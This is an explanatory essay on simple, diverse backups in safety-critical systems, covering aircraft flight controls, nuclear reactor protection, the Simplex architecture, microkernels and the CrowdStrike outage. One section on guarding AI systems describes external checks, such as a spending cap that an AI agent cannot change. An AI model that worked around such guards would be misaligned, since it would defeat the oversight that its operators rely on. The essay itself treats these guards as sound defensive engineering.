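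False readings from one sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air sensor was off by about 21° because it had been miscalibrated during a repair. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the Ethiopian Airlines sensor's false readings, while American investigators thought a bird had probably struck it.

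Al Jazeera's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025) mentions the usual explanation, that the flight-control software was poorly designed. This is fair, but the software did what Boeing had specified, so the error was in the design and not the coding. Separate teams working from that specification would probably have written programs that all relied on the same sensor.

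MCAS lacked diversity and also made no use of the redundancy already on board. Alternating between the two sensors from flight to flight protected it no better than having only one. If each sensor has a one in 100,000 chance of failing on a flight, MCAS receives false data on one flight in 100,000 whichever sensor it uses. Comparing the two identical sensors would have revealed the fault on both accident flights.

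MCAS now compares the two sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5°. This both-of-two rule suits a system whose false alarms can be more dangerous than its absence, but it cannot identify which sensor is correct or detect an error that affects both equally. The new software also limits how often and how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that the pilots can overcome it with the control column. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the aircraft to return to service with these changes in November 2020.

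A third source would help with both problems. A US law passed in December 2022 requires Boeing to add a system that also estimates the angle of attack from other instruments, and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. The estimate provides some diversity, because a bird strike or bad calibration that affects a sensor need not affect the calculation. Airlines must fit the system to existing aircraft no later than three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10. Aircraft without it rely on comparing two similar sensors.

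### The 2025 A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account reproduced on NTSB Reports (2025). France's accident investigation bureau (BEA) reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other.

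Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls needed. A high-energy particle can change a bit in a chip from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Airbus traced the susceptibility to L104, a recent version of the ELAC software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. It warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could, at worst, overload the aircraft's structure.

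About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). RNZ (2025), citing industry sources, reported that roughly two-thirds needed only a return to the previous software, L103+. Others needed new hardware, probably because engineers could not load software into some of the older computers.

Software can make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that radiation particles probably strike aircraft computers quite often and that good designs prevent the bits they change from doing harm. Error-correcting memory repairs many of these bits but does not protect the processor's registers. The main defence is to have several units do the same calculation and compare the results. Software can also keep three copies of important data. Daniels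 helped to write landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that did this, storing one copy with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other unit did not check, and that the software had too few protections of its own. He calls this a guess. Based on the timing reported by the French investigators, the comparison may instead have detected the error and disconnected the ELAC, but only after the elevator had moved. The A320's design allows a short delay before disconnection, and a new function might have let the elevator move further during that delay than engineers had expected.

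In either case, the event does not show a need for more diversity. A particle normally affects only one chip, so even an identical second unit should produce a different answer and reveal the error. If radiation was the cause, the A320 had the redundancy it needed, but the new function either bypassed the comparison between units or acted before it was complete. Diversity would have mattered more if both ELACs had failed, since both ran the suspect software and the SECs did not.

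Australian investigators could not determine whether the trigger in the 2008 Qantas flight 72 incident was internal or external, and radiation remains unconfirmed as the cause of the 2025 incident. SIDC's *Single event upset*, an explanation from a Belgian solar research centre, is therefore too firm in calling the two triggers fundamentally different and attributing the Qantas incident to internal software and hardware problems.

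The NTSB's investigation is still open. The board published a preliminary report in January 2026 but has not given a probable cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft but allows airlines to install later versions that Airbus approves, as well as L103+.

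According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, Airbus had designed the update to protect against loss of control in flight, so the recall also removed that protection from aircraft that went back to the older software, L103+. Returning to L103+ was still sensible, because it had a long record of use and airlines had already been flying with the danger it did not protect against.

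## A complex system backed by a very simple one

Pilots of a Boeing 777 can bypass its main flight-control software and fly through simpler, mainly analogue units. Nuclear engineers have taken this idea further by pairing a capable computer system with a second system simple enough to analyse completely. Because the two systems are diverse and the second is simple, engineers can put an upper bound on how often both will fail, which is very hard to do for two complicated systems.

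### The backups at Sizewell B and in the UK EPR

Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in England, has two systems that can each shut down its reactor. A minister told Parliament that the computer-based primary system would protect against all faults and the non-computerised secondary system against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

Covering only the more frequent faults keeps the secondary system simple and still provides backup where it helps most. Suppose the primary system fails once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Without a backup, a fault that occurs once a year would go unprotected about once in 10,000 years, and one that occurs once in 1,000 years only about once in ten million years.

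Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, put the primary system at about 100,000 lines of code. The code is this long partly because the system also tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults. The secondary system uses magnetic logic devices called laddics instead of software. According to Percival and Bradbury (1992), in *The engineering specification, design and implementation of the Sizewell B reactor*, it also has its own sensors and its own switchgear for shutting down the reactor.

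The software still needed scrutiny despite the backup. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes a "special case procedure" that the nuclear inspectorate developed to assess it. In Hansard's *Sizewell B*, another minister said that the inspectorate would not consent to the software's use without an acceptable safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

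In 2009 the regulator objected to a newer design, the UK EPR, that had no such backup. The reactor, from the French companies EDF and Areva, relied on two computer platforms for protection. In the Health and Safety Executive's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, the inspector called the design overly complex and noted that both platforms originally came from the same company. Less important systems could also send signals into the main protection system, so their faults might affect it.

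The inspector's other main objection was to the claimed reliability. EDF and Areva said that one platform would fail once in 100,000 demands and the other once in 10,000. Nuclear standards and guidance limited the claim for any computer-based system to one failure in 10,000 demands, and the second platform had apparently not been developed to the standards for reactor protection. When the companies tried lower reliability figures, their estimates of the plant's overall risk rose close to or beyond the regulator's limits.

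The regulator suggested a hardware backup like the one in the EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland, which showed that adding one was practicable. EDF and Areva agreed. They also made communication from the main protection system one-way and reduced their claims for both platforms.

| Claimed failures on demand | Sizewell B | UK EPR in early 2009 | UK EPR as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| main computer system | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
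| second computer system | none | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| non-computerised system | 1 in 1,000 (implied) | none | 1 in 1,000 |
| all together | 1 in 10 million, for the most frequent faults | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion, if multiplied |

Littlewood and Rushby give a less demanding requirement for Sizewell B's computer system, one failure in 1,000 demands. For the UK EPR, the revised figures multiply to the same total as the original ones, so the revision didn't improve the calculated reliability. It did make the total depend less on software whose reliability nobody could demonstrate. Multiplying the figures is still valid only if the three systems fail independently.

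That was hard to establish. In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011), the inspector asked about sensors and actuators that more than one system might use. The regulator's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) explains that EDF and Areva later found that their two computer platforms shared some hardware and software components, and undertook to replace or avoid them.

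The new backup has four sets of equipment and acts automatically when two of them signal. It uses computerised parts only to announce its status and log data. But the final voting module needs electricity to trigger an action, so the inspector asked for an assessment of what a loss of power inside the backup would do. The companies had not finished the detailed design, and the inspector let them postpone the full demonstration of the backup's diversity.

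Hardware backups are now a general expectation in Britain. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) says that if the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one uses computers, another should not. Rolls-Royce has gone further in its design for a small reactor, giving the hardwired system a higher safety class than the main protection system. The regulator's *Step 2 assessment of Control and Instrumentation* (2024) calls this choice "an exemplar" for cyber security because it greatly reduces the risk of a cyber attack causing a serious release of radiation.

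### Why the product is valid

Littlewood's work on the assessment of Sizewell B in the early 1990s led him to ask how much credit such a backup deserves. He and Rushby consider a complex channel A and a simple channel B, either of which can make the plant safe. They call B "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no fault that could ever make it fail when needed. The calculation uses two numbers:

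- p is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand.
- q is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one such fault.

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= p × q

The last step is valid because B's imperfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so knowing that B has a fault doesn't change the chance that A will fail on the current demand. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most one in 100,000.

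This reasoning doesn't work for two failure rates, because if B fails on a demand, that demand is more likely to be difficult for A too, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

The difference matters even when the numbers are the same. Suppose A is known to fail on one demand in 1,000 and B on one in 100. B's failures could include every demand on which A fails, so the pair is guaranteed only to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, which is no better than A alone. Suppose instead that a development process produces 100 versions of B, of which 99 are perfect and one is faulty. Only a plant that receives the faulty version can have a joint failure, and it does so on at most one demand in 1,000, even if B fails whenever A does. Averaged over all 100 versions, the joint failure rate is at most one in 100,000 demands.

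That average describes how confident an engineer should be before knowing which kind of B the plant has. No actual plant has that failure rate, because each has either a perfect B or a faulty one.

Engineers also need different evidence for p and q. They can estimate p by running A on many realistic random demands, which is feasible for values down to about one in 10,000. For q, they need reasons to believe that B has no faults, such as a mathematical proof covering every possible input. Littlewood and Rushby think values of q between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing them. If B fails even once in testing, engineers can no longer claim it is perfect and have to replace the whole channel.

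### Uncertainty about p and q

The product of p and q is exact only if both are known. In practice assessors must estimate them, and their beliefs about one may affect their beliefs about the other. If A fails in testing, for example, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the plant needed, which would make a fault in B more likely too.

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the plant or misunderstood it. If they understood it, p and q are practically zero. If they misunderstood it, p is one in 500 and q is one in 50. On average p is one in 1,000 and q is one in 100, so multiplying the averages gives one in 100,000. The correct figure is half of 1/500 × 1/50, or one in 50,000, which is twice as high.

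Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding C, the probability of a shared problem that defeats both channels, such as a mistaken safety requirement:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q

They suggest a cautious value of one in 100,000 for C, partly because British nuclear guidance recommends that limit for claims about common-cause failures. With p at one in 1,000 and q at one in 100, the result is about two in 100,000. Reducing both p and q to one in 10,000 would cut their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over one in 100,000. The combined figures claimed for Sizewell B and the UK EPR are far lower, so they depend on much greater confidence that no shared cause exists.

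Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo proposed an alternative that requires no assumption about how the beliefs are related. An assessor who is 95% confident that p is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that q is, can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This is mathematically safe, but it does not limit how unreliable the system could be in the remaining 15% of cases.

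Perfection is also a very strict standard. A fault that appears once in a trillion demands would make B imperfect, although it would probably never matter. In 2017, Xingyu Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relaxed the requirement to "quasi-perfection", which means a failure rate so small that it is practically equivalent to perfection over the life of all the systems in use. If ε is that tiny rate and q is now the probability that B is worse than this, a simple version of the new limit is:

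P(system fails) ≤ p × q + ε

The extra term is there because a system with a quasi-perfect B can't fail more often than B does. With ε at one in 100 million, the earlier limit of one in 100,000 rises by only 0.1%. The change helps most when assessors have strong evidence that B almost never fails but can't rule out every fault. They still have to judge how p and q are related, and Zhao and colleagues use cautious assumptions about this too.

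### Perfect checks of the wrong thing

A mathematical proof shows only that a channel meets its specification, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore define a channel as perfect if it prevents the dangerous failures, regardless of its written requirements. A flawed specification then counts towards q, or towards C if both channels share it.

A system's specification can prevent a working monitor from helping, as happened on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks and used whichever one appeared healthier. That computer generated the right commands but could not send them because of a fault. A separate unit was monitoring the fuel levels, but the aircraft ignored its low-fuel warning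 unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers ignored the separate warning because the fuel computers had better data and they wanted to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have preferred a monitor that checked whether fuel was correctly distributed between the tanks. It would have detected the problem much earlier, and the condition it checks comes directly from what keeps the aircraft safe, whereas a check against the software's detailed requirements could repeat a mistake in them.

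Monitors can also act when they should not. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had received roll rates of more than 40 degrees per second, treated them as impossible and reset part of the electronics, but the aircraft was in fact rolling that fast. The monitor met its specification, so proving that it did would not have prevented the reset.

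The product p × q does not apply to false alarms, since the monitor can cause one by itself. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect may be low enough for missed hazards, but that the chance may need to be one in a million if false alarms are dangerous. Testing can ease this requirement by showing that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm. Making the monitor's response less drastic also helps. A mistaken fuel warning to the pilots does little harm, while mistakenly blanking their displays could be fatal.

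### The Simplex architecture

A robot or an aircraft may need a backup that keeps controlling it instead of shutting it down. Lui Sha developed a design for this called Simplex. A complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple, verified controller stands by, and a small piece of decision logic chooses between them.

The decision logic checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over, and doesn't need to check whether the complex controller is working correctly. The conditions in which the simple controller could keep the machine safe form the recovery region, which is smaller than the set of all safe conditions. The logic switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves this region.

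Suppose a cart with a top speed of 4 metres per second must not hit a wall, and its simple controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second per second. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, so the cart needs 4 metres to stop from top speed. If the logic checks the cart ten times a second, the cart can travel another 0.4 metres before the next check. The logic therefore has to start braking when a cart at top speed is within 4.4 metres of the wall. Even if the complex controller is a large neural network with many faults, none of them can drive the cart into the wall.

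Engineers often describe the recovery region of a more complicated machine with a function such as:

V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ 1

Here x is a list of measurements, such as position, speed and tilt, and P is a table of numbers. The engineers choose P so that every condition with V(x) at or below 1 is safe, and so that V always falls while the simple controller is running. Under that controller, a machine that starts with V(x) at or below 1 therefore stays safe. Calculating V takes a few multiplications and additions, however complex the main controller is.

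The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine. If the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 1 metre per second per second, it needs 8 metres to stop and will hit the wall at nearly 3 metres per second. Engineers can assume poor brakes from the start, but the decision logic will take over earlier and more often, and the cart will be slower at its job. An error in the position sensor would affect both controllers and the decision logic.

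Sha and colleagues tested a newer version in 2025, both in simulation and on a real four-legged robot. The main controller was a neural network that kept learning as the robot moved. When safety was at risk, a controller based on a physical model of the robot took over, and the network also learned from what this controller did. The results support using Simplex with learned controllers, but the conditions were favourable because sensors can directly measure most of what makes a walking robot unsafe, such as its tilt and height.

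### Guards for AI systems

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) extend these ideas to AI more generally. They argue that engineers can't currently understand a learned model well enough to justify relying on it where failures must be very rare, and that testing alone can't make up for this. They would surround the model with less complex systems, which they call guards, instead of trying to assure the model itself. Some guards would be conventional systems that engineers can assure to a high standard.

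This works best when the guard has an exact condition to check. If an AI system plans a railway timetable, for example, a short program can check that no two trains occupy the same stretch of track at the same time. The program checks the finished timetable, so it works even if nobody understands the methods the AI used. As with the A340, the check protects only against the dangers that someone thought to include.

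Many dangers are harder to define or detect. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car, whose guard needs the positions of other vehicles. Calculating a safe distance is simple, but finding the vehicles in a camera image usually takes machine learning. If the car and its guard rely on the same vision model, and that model misses one obstacle in 10,000, the guard will miss that obstacle too, even if its own code is perfect.

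A learned guard also weakens the p × q result. Nobody could credibly claim that a large vision model will never make a dangerous mistake, so q is practically 1 and the limit becomes p, the failure rate of the main system alone. The guard may still prevent many failures, but to show this, engineers have to measure how often the two models fail together. That is impractical when the rate is very low, as it was for independently written programs.

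Bloomfield and Rushby propose nesting the guards. The first guard might use machine learning to perceive its surroundings, with a simpler or different system guarding it, and so on until the last guard, which is conventional. On a car, the last guard might be a radar that brakes for any large object directly ahead. It wouldn't need to recognise the object, but it might also brake for a harmless metal sign, and it wouldn't help with a cyclist approaching from the side. The last guard therefore covers fewer dangers than the earlier ones, much as Sizewell B's secondary system covers only the more likely faults. But unlike Sizewell B's engineers, who could list the faults in advance, a car's designers can't list everything that may happen on a road.

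The problem is greater for general-purpose AI, such as a language model that answers questions on any subject. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who asked and why, and no short program can decide that. Bloomfield and Rushby expect such systems to rely more on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. They accept that resilience is not enough where a single failure would be catastrophic or irreversible, but think the same methods could give early warning of near misses.

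Engineers can sometimes replace a question that has no simple test with one that has. A program can't reliably judge whether every payment made by an AI agent is sensible, but a few lines of code can stop the agent spending more than £100 a day. The limit will block some useful payments and allow some foolish ones, but it caps the daily loss without anyone having to understand the agent, provided every payment goes through the check and the agent can't change the limit.

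## Small trusted code in computer security, and the CrowdStrike outage

Security engineers want any code that controls access to files or memory to be as small as possible and, like the AI agent's spending limit, impossible to bypass or alter. They have the strongest case for economy of design, because an attacker who finds one flaw in such code may not need another.

### Why flaws in protection code stay hidden

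In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles, starting with economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design simple. They thought this was good advice for any system, but gave a particular reason to follow it in protection code. Normal use doesn't reveal a flaw that allows improper access, because ordinary users don't attempt such access.

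A worn pump eventually stops and somebody notices, but a security flaw in software can stay hidden. For example, a file server might check permissions correctly except when a file name is exactly 256 characters long, in which case it opens the file for anyone. Tests with realistic inputs would probably miss the flaw, and the server could run for ten years without a complaint until someone used such a name on purpose.

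Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that people have to inspect protection code line by line, which is practical only if there is little of it. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 90 hours to read a program of 9,000 lines, and about 130 years of full-time work to read one of 26 million lines, the size of the Linux kernel in 2018.

A plant with two pumps loses its cooling only if both fail, but an attacker usually needs a flaw in only one privileged module, so adding modules to protection code tends to increase the risk. If each module independently has a 1% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one does is 5% in a system with five modules and 87% in a system with 200.

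Redundancy can still help if every part has to agree. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, recommends mechanisms that need two keys, which different people can hold. Adding a second, different lock to a door makes burglary harder, but adding a second door with a different lock makes it easier because the burglar can choose the weaker one. The second door is still useful to an owner whose first lock has jammed.

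### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a checker that controls all access to a system's data. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force and listed three requirements. The monitor must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe a very small checker of this kind, a hardware register that holds the running program's first memory address and the number of addresses it may use. If these are 5,000 and 1,000, the program may use addresses 5,000 to 5,999, and the hardware compares every memory reference with those limits. Only a privileged program called the supervisor can change the register, and the same hardware keeps other programs out of the supervisor's memory.

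The comparison is simple enough to analyse completely, but the supervisor sets the numbers it uses, and a mistake in those numbers would make even a perfect comparison ineffective. The analysis therefore has to cover the supervisor as well, and the supervisor's modern equivalent has become enormous.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, makes some mistakes easier to notice. A forgotten rule locks out a legitimate user, who will complain. In a system that allows access unless a rule forbids it, a forgotten rule may let in an intruder, who won't report the mistake.

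### The seL4 proof

An operating system's core, the kernel, runs in the processor's privileged mode, where any code can bypass the system's protections. *The Jury Is In*, by Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), puts the Linux kernel at 26 million lines of code and cites an estimate of 60–65 million for Windows. Even at an optimistic rate of one fault per 2,000 lines, they would expect about 13,000 faults in Linux and 30,000 in Windows.

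A microkernel does only the work that needs privileged mode, such as keeping programs apart and passing messages between them. Device drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs. The microkernel seL4 has about 9,000 lines of code, so it would contain four or five faults at the same optimistic rate.

Gernot Heiser, one of the creators of the seL4 kernel, writes in *seL4* that it was the first kernel with a mathematical proof that its code matches a specification of what it should do. According to *Microkernels really do improve security* (2018), on his blog microkerneldude, the original proof took about 12 person-years, with many more since. The cost was two to three times that of developing a similar system with ordinary quality assurance.

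Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality, so that one program can't change or read another's data without permission.

The original proof, published in 2009, assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, a small amount of assembly code and the hardware were correct. Researchers later extended it to the compiled program, so users no longer had to trust the compiler, but the hardware still has to behave as the proof assumes. Biggs and colleagues describe a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver that could break this assumption. The driver needed access to a shared connection inside the phone, and an attacker who controlled the driver could use it to replace the start-up software and take control before the kernel started.

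Small size alone does not make trusted code secure. Heiser notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in operating systems based on the commercial microkernels QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

Microkernels were also slow in the 1980s, because programs must exchange messages to get services that a large kernel provides directly. Speed is now a weak objection. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimates that for a workload that calls the operating system 61,000 times a second, the extra switching would use about 4% of one 3-gigahertz processor core.

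### How many Linux flaws a small kernel would stop

Biggs and colleagues tested the case for small kernels by asking what an attacker could do with each known critical Linux flaw if the same service ran on a microkernel. They examined all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that had a severity score of 9 or more out of 10 in late 2017. Two of them classified each flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little information to classify.

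They judged the damage to an imaginary program that does security-critical work and needs the network, stored files and the display.

| Effect of using a microkernel | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| no effect on the program | 33 | 29% |
| no effect if the kernel is also proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| attacker can only stop a service the program uses | 19 | 17% |
| attacker can read or change some of its data | 43 | 38% |
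| still critical | 5 | 4% |

A verified microkernel would therefore have eliminated 40% of the critical flaws, and 96% would no longer have been critical. Running the faulty service outside the kernel would have eliminated most of that 40% without any proof. One example was a driver for wireless devices that copied too much data from the network into memory. An attacker could use this flaw to crash the Linux kernel or perhaps take control of it, but on a microkernel the attacker would control only the driver.

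The results support small kernels, but they probably overstate the benefit. The imaginary program has no faults of its own and protects itself from the services it uses, for example by encrypting whatever it sends over the network. Biggs and colleagues acknowledge that most existing programs don't do this. They also count only the Linux flaws that a new design would remove, not the new flaws programmers would introduce while rewriting Linux's services as separate programs. Classifying the flaws required judgement, and Heiser had a stake in the result. The sampling error of about nine percentage points is small compared with these uncertainties.

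### What remains outside the core

In 62 of the 112 cases, or 55%, the attacker could still damage a service that the imaginary program depends on. A microkernel system needs a file system just as Linux does. Moving that code out of the kernel limits what an attacker gains from a fault, but it doesn't make the code shorter or more correct. If a program's main purpose is to keep files secret, a flaw that exposes all the files may be nearly as bad as one that exposes the whole machine.

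The small kernel is also a single point of failure, because every program on the machine depends on it and no different kernel can take over if it fails. Its users rely on a very low chance that it contains any fault, as with the simple channel in Littlewood and Rushby's calculation. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that focusing on mechanisms that are "logically impossible to defeat" can create false confidence in the whole system. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's password doesn't need a flaw in the kernel.

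### The CrowdStrike outage

Security companies often add their own code to the kernel, which makes the privileged part of the system larger. On 19 July 2024, a fault in such code disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers.

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security product that watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it is a kernel driver, which can see when programs start or files change and can block them. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the software, called the sensor, and between releases it sends out files describing patterns of suspicious behaviour, which the driver compares with activity on the machine.

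CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a sensor version released in February 2024. That version introduced patterns for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Their definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the driver did not read the missing input. One of the patterns sent out on 19 July required a comparison in that field, so the driver read past the end of its list of 20 inputs, treated the value there as a memory address and tried to read from that address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

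CrowdStrike had several opportunities to find the mismatch.

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| building the sensor software | did not compare the numbers of inputs |
| 12 automated test cases | all had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| stress test in March | used a pattern that matched any value |
| four earlier releases of patterns | all had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| validator for new pattern files | assumed that the sensor supplied 21 inputs |
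| the driver while running | did not check the length of the list |

These layers were far from independent. The tests and earlier releases all missed the fault because of the same wildcard, so each success added less evidence than it seemed to. The validator compared new patterns with the definition, which correctly listed 21 inputs, so it could not detect that the sensor's code supplied only 20. Loading each new pattern file on a test machine before release would have been a much simpler check, and the faulty file would probably have crashed that machine. CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern before releasing it.

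The hidden mismatch illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for inspecting privileged code, although it caused a crash rather than a break-in. The data in the pattern files determined which memory the driver read, so a bad value could do as much harm as a bad instruction. CrowdStrike emphasises that these files are configuration data and not code, which matters for certification because the company can change the data without submitting a new driver to Microsoft for testing.

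### Privileged code and simultaneous updates

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the faulty file was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. In those 78 minutes it reached Windows machines that were online and running the February version of the sensor or later. Falcon's Mac and Linux users were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the 8.5 million affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still broad because many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. About 99% of Falcon's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

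The fault stopped whole computers because the driver ran in the kernel, and it stopped millions of them because CrowdStrike sent the same file to everyone at once. The table shows roughly what would have happened if the company had changed either condition, assuming it would have noticed the fault after updating 1% of the machines.

| | Update sent to everyone | Update sent to 1% first |
|---|---|---|
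| faulty code in the kernel | 8.5 million computers stop | 85,000 computers stop |
| faulty code outside the kernel | 8.5 million keep running without full protection | 85,000 keep running without full protection |

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to pattern files, so customers with an older sensor were safe only if their version dated from before February.

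CrowdStrike sent updates this quickly because customers who wait a day for an update are exposed to new attacks for that day. But updating a small group first and waiting briefly is enough to catch a fault that appears as quickly as this one did. CrowdStrike now releases pattern files in stages, collects data before each larger stage, and lets customers control when they receive the files.

An organisation can also protect itself by using different security products on different machines. Suppose each of two products crashes every machine running it in one year out of 100, independently of the other. If all the organisation's machines run the same product, it loses all of them in one year out of 100. If it divides them equally between the two, it loses half of them in about two years out of 100, but loses all of them in the same year only once in 10,000 years. Installing both on every machine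 would be worse than either arrangement, because all the machines would crash in about two years out of 100.

An organisation that uses two security products has to divide the computers doing each job between them. An airport that puts one product on its check-in computers and the other on its baggage computers may have to stop work if either product fails. If it uses both products in each group, it can keep operating slowly when one fails. Two products also have two sets of flaws, and an attacker may need to get into only one machine to reach the organisation's data, so using both protects against outages better than against data theft.

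Perrow's warning that safety devices can cause accidents fits the outage well, but the outage doesn't show that the machines would have been safer without a security product. The relevant comparison is with a product that does the same job using less privileged code and slower updates.

### What Microsoft had changed by 2026

Security companies had practical reasons for running code in the kernel. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) lists a view of the whole system, the ability to start before malicious software can load, better performance in some cases and resistance to tampering. Tamper resistance matters because an intruder with administrator rights will usually try to switch off the security product.

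Two of the requirements for a reference monitor therefore conflict, because putting a large product in the kernel makes it harder to tamper with but makes the privileged code harder to analyse. A crash there is also more serious, because a kernel can't simply restart one of its own failed parts as it can an ordinary program. Microsoft recommended keeping only a minimal sensor in the kernel to collect data and enforce decisions. The rest of the product, including the code that reads update files, would run outside it. With that design, CrowdStrike's faulty comparison could have crashed one program without stopping Windows.

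This required changes to Windows. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that security products would be able to run in user mode, where ordinary applications run, starting with a private preview for security companies. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reported that companies in Microsoft's programme also committed to releasing updates gradually and testing their incident response.

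Microsoft made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. As Microsoft's *What's next* explains, Windows now notifies security products running in user mode about activity involving files, programs and system settings, and the products can have Windows block that activity. Windows can also recover if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up.

Few customers will have benefited yet. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to support the platform in some products before the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview version of Microsoft's Defender were due to follow in early 2027, and several other companies gave dates in the first half of that year. CrowdStrike described the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel-level protection, which suggests that the company will keep its kernel driver. If so, the amount of privileged code may not fall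 much at first, although CrowdStrike could move the riskiest work out of the kernel.

The new platform also concentrates risk, because products from competing companies will depend on the same Microsoft code for information about the system. A fault in that code could disable all of them or leave them unable to monitor the system. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise mechanisms that all users share, partly because a mistake in one can harm everyone. The tradeoff still seems worthwhile, because those products already depend on the Windows kernel, and one shared interface is easier to inspect than a separate driver from each company. Sharing that interface does make it more important to release Windows updates gradually.

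### Cheaper proofs and searches for flaws

AI tools that write proofs and find flaws could weaken the case for small code, which rests largely on how much work it takes to inspect code. According to the 2018 post on Heiser's blog, verifying Linux is "completely out of the question" because the effort grows with the square of the code's size. Linux is about 2,900 times as large as seL4, so at that rate its proof would take more than eight million times the effort, or about 100 million person-years.

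That judgement predates current AI tools, but the same rule shows how much cheaper they would have to make proofs to cover larger programs. If AI made proofs 100 times cheaper, the original seL4 budget would cover ten times as much code, or about 90,000 lines. If it made them 10,000 times cheaper, the budget would cover about 900,000 lines. These figures would be too low if AI-written proofs grow more slowly with code size than human-written ones did.

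Dividing the code into small parts would also reduce the work. Under the same rule, and at the original level of effort, verifying a single block of 900,000 lines would take about 120,000 person-years, while verifying 100 separate parts of 9,000 lines each would take 1,200, plus the work of proving that the parts fit together. Economy of design would therefore remain valuable even if proofs took much less work, but engineers could apply it to each part instead of keeping the whole system small.

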